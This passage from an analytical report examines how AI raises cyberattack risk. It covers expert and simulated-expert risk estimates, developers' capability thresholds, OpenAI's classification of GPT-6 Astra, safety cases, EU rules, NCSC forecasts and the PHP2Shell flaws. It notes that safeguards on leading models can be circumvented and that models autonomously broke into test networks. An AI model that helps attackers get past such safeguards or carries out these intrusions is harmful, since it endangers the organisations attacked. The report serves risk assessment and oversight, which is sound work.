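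The experts' confidence was also a poor guide. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value with AI, apparently without looking at the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

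### Simulated experts for the rest

Doing the same for all nine scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates, and a single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, each with an invented background, such as ten years of network defence or a career in intelligence. For every question, the AI analysed the benchmark task, made an estimate, checked it for overconfidence and gave a final answer. One human expert reviewed all the results for implausible values.

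Murray and colleagues also ran the simulated experts on scenario 5, where they could compare them with human experts. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. Three of the factors multiplied in the formula are quantities, so estimates 70% lower on all three would make the total 37 times smaller. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

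The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because the same AI produced all five sets of answers. They also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too. The harder task may have looked less relevant to the attack. Murray and colleagues did find other signs that the simulated answers were sensible. For example, the estimates moved in the right direction when the attacker became more skilled or the defences improved, although this doesn't show that they changed by the right amount.

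### Combining the answers

Murray and colleagues arrange the factors of each scenario in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked uncertain quantities, with the benchmark scores at the top. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation to show how much the result could vary. Each of its many runs picks one expert at random, draws a random value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values.

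Taking all the values in a run from one expert preserves the disagreement between experts. An expert who expects AI to help with everything produces high totals, and a sceptic produces low ones. Mixing their answers within a run would push most totals towards the middle and make the group look more certain than it is.

The resulting range reflects the experts' uncertainty about average harm, not how much harm could vary from one year or one attack to another. That variation matters if a few attacks do most of the damage. If one attack in a thousand causes a thousand times as much harm as each of the others, it accounts for about half of all the harm, but an expert thinking about a typical attack could easily leave it out. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risk in such cases and recommend modelling extreme events separately.

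### What the estimates show

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimate more harm with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. They estimate considerably more still with an AI that masters both benchmarks. The largest immediate increase is in scenario 1, in which an amateur sends phishing emails. Otherwise, the estimates show no clear pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

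The exceptions are ransomware against large companies and espionage by a top state operation, where estimated harm falls with the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts reasoned that an unreliable tool would get in the way of attackers who were already very skilled. Small reductions in several factors then multiplied into a large one. But part of the fall comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The baseline ranges are often lopsided, like the 1 to 40 groups in scenario 5, and their long upper tails pull up the average. The simulated experts tended to give narrower, more even ranges, which lowered the average.

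The formula that Murray and colleagues use for the average of such a quantity shows how this happens:

average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

With a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, the average is 13.5. If an estimator thinks that AI changes nothing but gives a narrower range of 8 to 12, the average falls to 10 and the estimated harm drops by about a quarter. The same effect may have made the increases in other scenarios look smaller than the experts' reasoning implied.

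The factor that contributes most to the increase varies by scenario, but it is never the number of attempts per actor. The simulated experts thought that a lack of infrastructure and the risk of arrest would limit attempts. Murray and colleagues calculated each factor's share of the increase using Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint result fairly among its causes. When factors multiply, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its own increase. For example, if AI doubled the number of actors and quadrupled the chance of success, the number of actors would account for a third of the increase and the chance of success for two-thirds.

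Execution, Initial Access and Impact were the tactics that gained the most overall, though not in every scenario. The estimated number of ransomware groups attacking small firms rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed, so AI didn't clearly bring larger companies within their reach. Among electricity companies, more attackers went after the large ones, but the number of successful attacks rose more for the small ones.

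Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They call the results illustrative and consider them more useful for comparing risks and showing the direction of change. That seems right for comparisons within a scenario. If there are 30 ransomware groups instead of the assumed 10, the estimates with and without AI could both be three times too low, but the ratio between them would be unaffected. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable because the simulated experts supplied nearly all the estimates, and nobody has checked whether those experts are equally cautious about an amateur's phishing email and a state's attack on a power company.

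### Access, failed steps and skills the tests leave out

Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker in a scenario has full use of the AI, without safeguards, because people can still get around the safeguards on leading models. The assumption is reasonable for a downloadable model, but for a restricted one it leads to an estimate of the harm that would occur if the restriction failed completely.

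They suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That chance should apply only to the harm AI adds, because attackers who can't get the AI can still attack without it. Suppose a scenario causes $10 million of harm a year without AI and $30 million if every attacker uses it. If 40% of otherwise similar attackers get the AI and use it, the expected harm is $18 million. Multiplying the whole $30 million by 40% would give $12 million, which is too low.

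The formula also ignores partial success. In scenario 5, an attack that encrypts a firm's files but fails to copy them counts as a failure, even though the firm may be unable to work for a week. Some ransomware groups now only steal data and skip the encryption, so the scenario doesn't cover them. Counting these cases would raise the estimated harm both with and without AI.

Requiring success at every step also magnifies small errors. Scenario 5 has nine uncertain tactics before the victim decides whether to pay. If the experts put each chance 10% below its true value, the calculated chance of success would be 39% of the true one. Experts may well make this mistake when an attacker uses a tactic repeatedly. For example, an attacker might move between machines a dozen times, learning from each attempt, and the expert has to cover all of those attempts with one percentage. In *Harmonizing AI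 Safety Thresholds*, multiplying the chances of success at each stage gave a far lower figure than a test of the whole attack, so errors of this kind could be large.

The most serious weakness may be that neither benchmark tests deception or persuasion. Scenario 1 depends almost entirely on these skills, yet it shows the largest increase from the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts predicted that increase based on a prior assumption that AI could write personalised emails and research their recipients. The prediction may be right, but the hacking scores contributed little to it. If a new AI were much more persuasive but no better at hacking, the estimate would not change.

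The human experts had the same difficulty with ransom payments, one of the factors on which they disagreed most. Some thought that an AI good at hacking would probably also be a good negotiator. Others argued that this had been truer of older models, and that newer training methods can produce an AI that is excellent at technical work but not much better at writing. Researchers would learn far more about this from a test of negotiation than from a harder hacking test.

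### When attackers and defenders react

If AI doubled attackers' chance of success and nothing else changed, the formula would give twice the harm. But the extra profit could attract many more groups, raising harm fourfold or tenfold. Better defences in response to losses, government action and a shortage of easy victims could instead keep harm from rising much. Defenders could also use AI to find their own flaws before attackers do. Any of these changes could affect the total more than a better estimate for Lateral Movement would.

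Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a better chance of success would probably attract more attackers, and that they don't measure this effect. The experts may have accounted for some of it, because they had to consider whether AI would draw in new people when they estimated the number of groups. Statistical methods can model factors that rise and fall together, but Murray and colleagues left them out to keep the first version simple. These methods would also require the experts to estimate more numbers with even less data.

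The cyber estimates leave out defenders' reactions, on the expectation that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders. That is plausible when the defender is a small firm with no security staff, but less so when it is a large software company. Even slow defenders adapt eventually, so the estimates apply best to the period before they do. The calculation does not include the length of that period.

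A simpler method would be to describe an AI model to the experts in detail and ask them how much damage it would cause in a year. They could consider profit, policing, better defences and anything else they thought important. This method would also expose disagreements that a formula can hide. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree with how the formula chosen by the organisers combines their answers.

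Experts answering a broad question may each have a different attack in mind, and their answers don't show which part of it worries them. Murray and colleagues argue that smaller questions are easier to answer and reveal where defences would do the most good. They also admit that experts answering narrow questions may imagine different methods at each step, so their combined answers may describe an attack that makes no sense as a whole.

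Which estimate is more useful depends partly on the decision it will inform. Someone choosing between better backups and better monitoring needs the breakdown by tactic, while someone deciding whether to release an AI model mainly needs the total. Asking the same experts to estimate the total directly would be an easy way to check the formula's result. If the two differed tenfold, either the experts or the formula would have left out something important.

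## How do developers and regulators turn the evidence into decisions?

The leading AI developers mostly set their cyber limits as capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger protections. They don't state these limits in dollars of expected harm. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But the frameworks differ on what counts as too capable, and under most of them the company judges how much protection is enough.

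### What the thresholds specify

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, which Jackson and colleagues reprint. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger attack operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

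The table compares these with Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Threshold | Attacker | Target | Baseline | Size of harm | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not named | Reasonably hardened systems, or any with useful flaws | Today's bottlenecks | Not given | No release until safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not named | Hardened systems | None | Not given | The same, plus safeguards during development |
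| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Not named | Not named | "Sufficient uplift" over something unstated | "Severe scale" | General release only after an internal body accepts the safety argument |
| Meta | Not named | Company networks and popular software with best-practice protection | Black-market prices, or a month's work by experts | "Widespread economic damage", for fraud only | Withhold the model or stop developing it, depending on how much it helps |

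None of these thresholds specifies the type of attacker or quantifies the harm. The type of attacker matters because the same model might help an amateur enormously but an intelligence agency hardly at all. Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that doubled ransomware attacks on small firms could ruin many of them without causing harm close to that scale.

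Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research, but no separate threshold for cyberattacks. This may be because the policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. An earlier version described a worrying level of cyber ability, and Jackson and colleagues note that a separate Anthropic compliance document has tiers for cyber offence.

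Anthropic has nevertheless restricted models because of their hacking ability. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company held its model back from general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. The commentary also notes that Anthropic uses hacking tests to judge "distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. A real improvement on high-risk tests, including tests of cyber offence, is one sign that distillation has succeeded. Outsiders can't predict Anthropic's next decision without a published threshold.

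### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the fullest recent example of a threshold in use. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the unreleased model, based on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). After more testing, it concluded on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later.

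*OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that the evidence included public and private benchmarks, and that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. In July, the most capable American models had built complete exploits for only about half of that benchmark's 41 browser flaws. But those flaws were already known, and one of the two ways to reach Critical requires finding new ones. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence that Astra can exploit flaws but little evidence that it can discover them. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, reports that Astra did find previously unknown flaws.

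This evidence does not cover who would attack whom. In the next step under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI uses threat models that account for the model's safeguards to estimate how likely severe harm is once people can use the model. OpenAI therefore classified Astra based on what it could do, and decided to release it based on how much risk the company thought would remain.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, to reduce that risk, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it and monitored sessions in which it used tools. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted that the limits would also block some of defenders' legitimate work on fixing flaws.

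Deciding how much protection is enough is harder. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the framework's second version, calls the framework's safeguards against misuse a fine direction but says the level of assurance required is very unclear. The post also calls the High threshold vague, since its wording might not cover a model that makes human hackers far more productive before it automates anything. The post considers misuse of a hosted model relatively low-stakes, because the company will probably notice small-scale misuse first and can then withdraw the model. That is less reassuring when an attack takes only hours, as Astra's later attacks on AISI's simulated networks did.

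The same post described the Critical threshold as extremely high. Astra reached it less than a year and a half after OpenAI adopted it, and OpenAI has no higher level. GPT-6.2 Astra later solved the Zero Energy range in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took, but a two-level scale can't show that difference. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August.

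### Arguing that a model can't do it

When OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities, it gave up the simplest argument for safety, that the model isn't able to do the harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) showed how to make this argument properly in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their template breaks one large claim about cyber risk into smaller ones that somebody can check:

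1. The model lacks the capabilities that would create an unacceptable cyber risk.
2. A list of risk models covers the important ways in which it could cause such harm.
3. Each risk model has "proxy tasks", tests that stand in for what the model would have to do in a real attack.
4. The testers ran those tasks under conditions that would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model failed.

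Suppose a developer worries that a criminal group will use its model to take over company networks. The developer could choose a cyber range as the proxy task and argue that a model which can't get through the range couldn't get through a real network. The lack of defenders in most ranges strengthens this argument, because a model that fails without opposition would presumably do worse against a security team. It also makes a success on the range less alarming.

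The argument still depends on the fourth claim. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but AISI thinks it might have with more time or different instructions. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail every attempt in about 6% of ten-attempt tests.

As models pass more tests, developers have less evidence that the models are incapable of attacks. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed for AISI, so a developer can't use that range to show that either model is incapable. A pass removes the reason for believing the model safe, but it doesn't prove the model dangerous, because the proxy task may be easier than the real attack. The developer can look for a harder test, but must then explain why a model that passes the old test and fails the new one is harmless. Otherwise the developer has to argue from its safeguards,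 its control over access or the state of defences, and a capability test can't establish any of those.

Anthropic met the same difficulty with automated research. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It had dropped fixed tests in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often to approve in advance. Instead, it would argue for each model that the model was far enough from the thresholds.

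OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as a long-term aim. OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour. The guidelines mainly cover keeping a model under control during training, so they don't replace a safety case about what criminals would do with it afterwards.

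### The Berkeley criticism

Jackson and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity compared the companies' thresholds in January 2026. They found that the thresholds tend to share the same elements. Five companies mention zero-days or exploit development, for example, but only OpenAI and Meta mention automating a complete attack. The researchers raised five objections to how companies use these elements.

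They thought companies concentrated too much on new and spectacular attacks. For example, they considered it unlikely at the time that AI would take over a fully patched, well-protected network from start to finish, as in Meta's scenario. That looks much more likely after Zero Energy. But their broader point, that companies may overlook gradual improvements in ordinary attacks, fits the cases Anthropic published in September, in which attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords and outdated software.

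Another objection was that thresholds are treated as yes-or-no questions. A model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as risky, even when tests can't reliably distinguish the two. Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" make it even harder to tell where the line is. Companies also don't always make clear whether they are assessing the model alone or the model as used by a novice or an expert.

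The last objection was that companies often compare a new model only with existing AI, so small increases in risk can add up (the "boiling frog" problem). Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this. The company promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own models add little to it. If its main justification for going ahead is that other companies' models already create the risk, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

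A few companies have used numbers in their risk criteria. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert to find zero-days. One of Meta's thresholds refers to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, and xAI defines a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An early version of OpenAI's framework would have counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled a hacker's productivity on key tasks. This was one of the few criteria that an uplift trial could have checked directly. OpenAI later removed it, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

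### A Bayesian network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues want to replace fixed thresholds with probabilities, using the kind of Bayesian network that Murray and colleagues built for SaferAI. Each node in the network is a quantity with several possible states, and new evidence about one node changes the estimates for the nodes linked to it.

Analysts can treat an expert's opinion as a certain number of past cases, which lets them combine it with real data instead of weighing the two by instinct. If an expert estimates a 30% success rate and the analyst gives that estimate the weight of 20 cases, it counts as 6 successes. If investigators then record 40 successes in 80 real cases, the combined estimate is 46 successes in 100 cases, or 46%.

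The researchers prefer this to heat maps, which depend on subjective labels, and to fault trees, which are hard to update. They also argue that Monte Carlo simulation usually needs established historical data. This objection is weaker because Murray and colleagues ran Monte Carlo simulations on their own Bayesian networks, using ranges that came largely from experts.

Jackson and colleagues used phishing to show how to build such a network. They divided AI's contribution into realistic content, targeting and automation, following earlier work by Schmitt and Flechais, and added two other factors, the volume of attacks and the defences.

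| Part of the network | Evidence in the paper | What else could inform it |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic content | Popular chatbots convincingly imitated well-known brands | Benchmarks and tests of content filters |
| Targeting | 54% of people clicked on messages from an automated system, as many as for human experts, against 12% for ordinary phishing | Benchmarks and reports on attackers' methods |
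| Automation | GPT-3.5 took 29 seconds on average to build a basic phishing page, but managed it in only 31% of attempts | Tests of multi-step planning, and the price of criminal AI services |
| Volume | 1.13 million recorded attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 275,000 five years earlier | Attack counts, and studies of how many people AI enables |
| Defences | Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms | Response times, and how many organisations can afford and use the tools |

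The click rates are the most useful evidence here, because they compare AI with both experts and ordinary phishing. The fourfold rise in attacks is much weaker evidence about AI, because the period starts more than two years before ChatGPT came out. The automation results come from an outdated model.

A network could combine the click rates with an analyst's judgment of a new model, as in this example with partly invented numbers. Suppose the analyst gives the model a 50% chance of running phishing as well as the automated system in that study. If it can, 54% of people who see a message will click, and if it can't, 12% will, so the expected click rate is 33%. If a new test leads the analyst to raise the 50% to 90%, the expected rate rises to about 50%. An email filter that stops nine messages in ten would then reduce clicks to about 5% of the people sent a message, if it worked equally well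 on both kinds of message.

The analyst can also run the network backwards. If the analyst first put the probability that the model was as good as the automated system at 50%, and then learned that somebody who saw one of the messages had clicked on it, that probability would rise to 82%. Jackson and colleagues call this diagnostic reasoning. They also suggest varying one node at a time to find which new capability would raise the risk most, or which defence would reduce it most. That could help a company decide what to test next.

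Their own phishing network is only an illustration, and they don't use it to judge an actual model. Its final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email, which is still several steps from any loss. Their example threshold includes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". They admit that this wording keeps some of the faults they criticise in the companies' thresholds, but argue that breaking it into measurable parts would make it precise.

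Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a standard method for turning a test result into a probability, a step on which the whole network depends. They also note that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree, and security companies may exaggerate threats such as phishing to sell protection. Like Murray and colleagues' formula, networks tend to ignore partial success. Analysts would also have to keep revising the network's structure and numbers as attackers changed their methods.

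A finished network is hard to check for a similar reason: there are no records of AI risks crossing an agreed limit. As one test, the researchers propose giving a network only the data available before a known campaign and seeing whether it predicts the campaign. Showing that the probabilities were right would take many such cases, because a single attack is consistent with almost any estimate above zero.

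### What the EU asks for

The European Union comes closer than the companies to requiring a full threat model. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, lists cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

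Under the Code, cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. It covers making attacks easier for new attackers and increasing the damage attackers can do. A signatory must develop scenarios of how this could happen, model the risk with methods that are at least state of the art, test the AI model, and estimate how probable and severe the harm would be.

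The Code lets a company choose its method and express its estimate as a number, a position on a risk matrix or a description in words. A dollar figure like Murray and colleagues' would qualify, and so could a well-argued judgement of "moderate". The company then compares this estimate with risk tiers it has defined in advance. These tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and they may also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

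METR (2025) drew mainly on this chapter for a template that companies can adapt. The template has separate parts for identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether to accept them, and estimating when models will reach higher tiers. Separating analysis from acceptance is useful because a company that agrees with its analysts about the danger still has to explain why it is going ahead.

OpenAI addresses the EU rules in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with its Preparedness Framework but may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also keeps some legal requirements out of its main policy. An outsider may therefore need to read two documents, with two definitions, to learn what a company has promised about cyber risk. GovAI, a research organisation, observes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the companies' voluntary frameworks also served as a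 foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act.

### Limits on capability or limits on harm?

One strong argument for limiting expected harm rather than underlying capability is that harm also depends on how a model is released. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards and access, so a capability limit would treat them identically. A limit on expected harm could permit one and forbid the other, and could also forbid a weaker model that anyone can download.

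Such a limit is hard to apply. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add up to $100 million a year in cyber losses. A company's best estimate for its new model is $40 million, but the plausible range runs from $5 million to $400 million. The company can release the model if the rule refers to the best estimate, but not if the company must be 95% sure of staying under the limit. Uncertainty this large is realistic, since human and simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study sometimes differed more than tenfold about how much AI increased the risk.

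Capability limits also leave uncertainty, but outsiders can partly check whether a model exceeds them. AISI can run a model on a cyber range and publish the result within weeks. Checking a forecast of yearly losses takes at least a year, and by then attackers will have newer models and defenders will have changed their systems. A company that wants to release its model also has an incentive to choose optimistic assumptions, as Koessler and colleagues warned.

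Jackson and colleagues expect capability tests to remain among the most important parts of setting thresholds. OpenAI already considers the likelihood of harm after a model crosses a threshold. People still disagree about how precisely a company should state that likelihood and who should be able to challenge it. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" gives outside critics very little to test. A published probability would at least show which assumptions the company had made about attackers, safeguards and defences, even if the number later turned out to be wrong.

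Even precise risk estimates wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues call this a question for society, because the people who would suffer from AI-enabled attacks mostly don't control the models. For now, companies largely answer it themselves. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve its risk reports. Its policy requires outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. At OpenAI, a group of its own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs.

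## Do real events bear the assessments out?

Some forecasts about AI and cyberattacks are now old enough to check. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published three since January 2024, and the period covered by the first has ended. Events can also test assessments that made no formal forecast. In October 2026, researchers using AI revealed two serious flaws in software used by most of the world's websites, and defenders watched to see how much damage attackers would do.

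### What would count as a check

A forecast can be checked if it has a deadline and an observable outcome, as in "Ransomware losses will double by the end of 2027." Testing a claim about AI also requires a way to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed. Losses might double because victims became more willing to pay, for example, even if AI had no effect.

A single outcome is also weak evidence about a forecaster who gives probabilities. If an agency correctly judges ten independent events to be 85% likely, there is about a 20% chance that all ten will happen, so one miss would be no reason to distrust the agency.

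The NCSC takes its wording from a standard British intelligence scale, in which each term stands for a range of probabilities. The examples come from the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), and the forecast to 2028 that accompanied its annual review in November 2026.

| Term | Approximate probability | Example |
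|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks (2024) |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 (2026) |
| Likely | 55–75% | Criminals' use of AI to get into systems will add to the ransomware threat (2024) |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences don't keep up (2025) |
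| Unlikely | 25–35% | Somebody will develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 (2025) |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | – |
| Remote chance | 5% or less | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 (2025) |

Some of these terms are easy to misread. A "realistic possibility" means close to even odds, and events rated "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten.

### What the NCSC expected of each attacker

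The three assessments cover similar types of attacker, though the NCSC changed some of the questions.

| Attackers | January 2024, to 2025 | May 2025, to 2027 | November 2026, to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Almost certainly best placed to use AI in advanced operations | The only attackers able to use AI's full potential in the near term | China, Russia and others highly likely to use AI routinely |
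| Organised criminals | Likely to gain some help, mainly with reconnaissance, deception and stealing data | Skilled criminals highly likely to get around safeguards and sell AI tools as a service | Ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on critical infrastructure highly likely |
| Novices, hackers for hire and activists | Almost certain to gain significantly in phishing, from a low base | Some help with gathering information and disruptive attacks, from a low base | Like other attackers, highly likely to become faster and more efficient |

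The ransomware forecast is in the criminals' row because criminals carry out most ransomware attacks. But it doesn't specify an attacker, so an attack by a state would also fulfill it.

In 2024, the NCSC also rated how much AI would help each type of attacker at each stage of an attack, using labels such as "minimal uplift" and "significant uplift". It expected AI to give novices no uplift in moving through a network, and all other attackers minimal uplift. A reader can check whether novices gained more from AI in phishing than in moving through networks, but not whether a gain was "moderate", because the ratings have no units.

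### How the first forecast turned out

The 2024 forecast was right about the direction of change, as far as the public record shows. Later that year, NCSC (2024) reported in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, said that AI had already made intrusions more efficient, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

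But these statements come from the forecaster and its partners, and none includes a number. The NCSC bases its assessments partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders can't repeat the check. Some support comes from outside government. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI very likely contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes between 2024 and 2025.

The NCSC also expected attackers to improve existing methods rather than invent new ones, and attackers in Anthropic's later cases mostly used familiar methods to break in. The NCSC's view that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 is also consistent with later events, since the best-known campaigns with AI agents came during 2025.

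The NCSC's forecast probably underestimated how much AI would help attackers once they were inside a network. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese spies had used Claude to do most of the hands-on work. Even if Anthropic somewhat overestimated the share, that is hard to reconcile with "minimal uplift" in moving through networks. The NCSC had assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", but it gave human-level general intelligence as an example. Coding agents that could hack fell well short of that, so the assumption doesn't explain the underestimate.

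The NCSC also wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had managed to use AI effectively. This test is too weak, because all three could increase for many other reasons and the rise would still appear to confirm the forecast.

### The forecasts still running

In May 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 because skilled people would have to stay involved. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in every run without anyone directing it, which makes that judgement look less likely to hold.

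Whether that already counts depends on how one reads the NCSC's forecast, which was about the "development" of such attacks. One could argue that AISI has seen one, although the model had a foothold from the start and no security team to evade. People were still involved in the real campaigns that Anthropic described in September 2026.

The NCSC also thought that AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest fixes. Models can now do this, as Ament and colleagues showed with the Firefox fixes. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that although software makers are finding far more flaws than before, experts haven't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

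Some of the newest warnings will be difficult to check. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warning of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents "in the coming months". "Real prospect" isn't on the probability scale, and "the coming months" has no end date.

The ransomware forecast has a clearer outcome, but it could come true without AI making anything worse. If criminals used AI-powered malware on a hospital they would have attacked anyway, the forecast would be correct, but AI's marginal risk could still be zero. States also already attack infrastructure. The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) describes a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russia's FSB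 security service. If the attack had worked, it could have cut off power to 500,000 people.

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result in December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He was responding to a capability test rather than a recorded increase in harm, though his advice may be good.

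### Two flaws in PHP

The programming language PHP runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, either flaw would let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

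AI made neglected flaws in PHP an urgent problem. A security audit found signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to use it to take over a server. PHP's small security team worried that any fix might break other software, and work repeatedly stalled. The flaws drew serious attention only in August 2026, after an outside review by AI companies (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Meanwhile, researchers at Calif had used AI to develop working exploits.

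The foundation gave fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release, but word got out early and the foundation had to publish information sooner than planned. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Japanese banks and airlines also suspended services.

*PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did. If so, the lead was short, since SecurityWeek's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches came out. Those attackers may have found the flaws themselves or got the details from someone else.

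The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. Yet officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen none succeed, according to The Next Web's *Millions of PHP2Shell attempts so far, but officials see no break-in* (2026). On 23 October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that criminals who run networks of hijacked devices had joined in, still without a confirmed success.

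The first confirmed successes were on decoys, servers that researchers set up to attract and record attacks. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed but mass attacks remain elusive*, Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful attacks on his decoys. He had configured them to make the attack easier, so the successes showed that the flaws were usable but not that attackers could use them reliably elsewhere. Nobody had publicly reported mass exploitation by that date.

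This is a large gap between capability and harm. In the terms of Murray and colleagues' formula, the number of attempts was enormous but the chance that each would succeed was tiny. A million attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, produce one expected break-in. An assessor who had looked only at how many websites ran PHP would have badly overestimated the damage.

### Why the wave of break-ins didn't come

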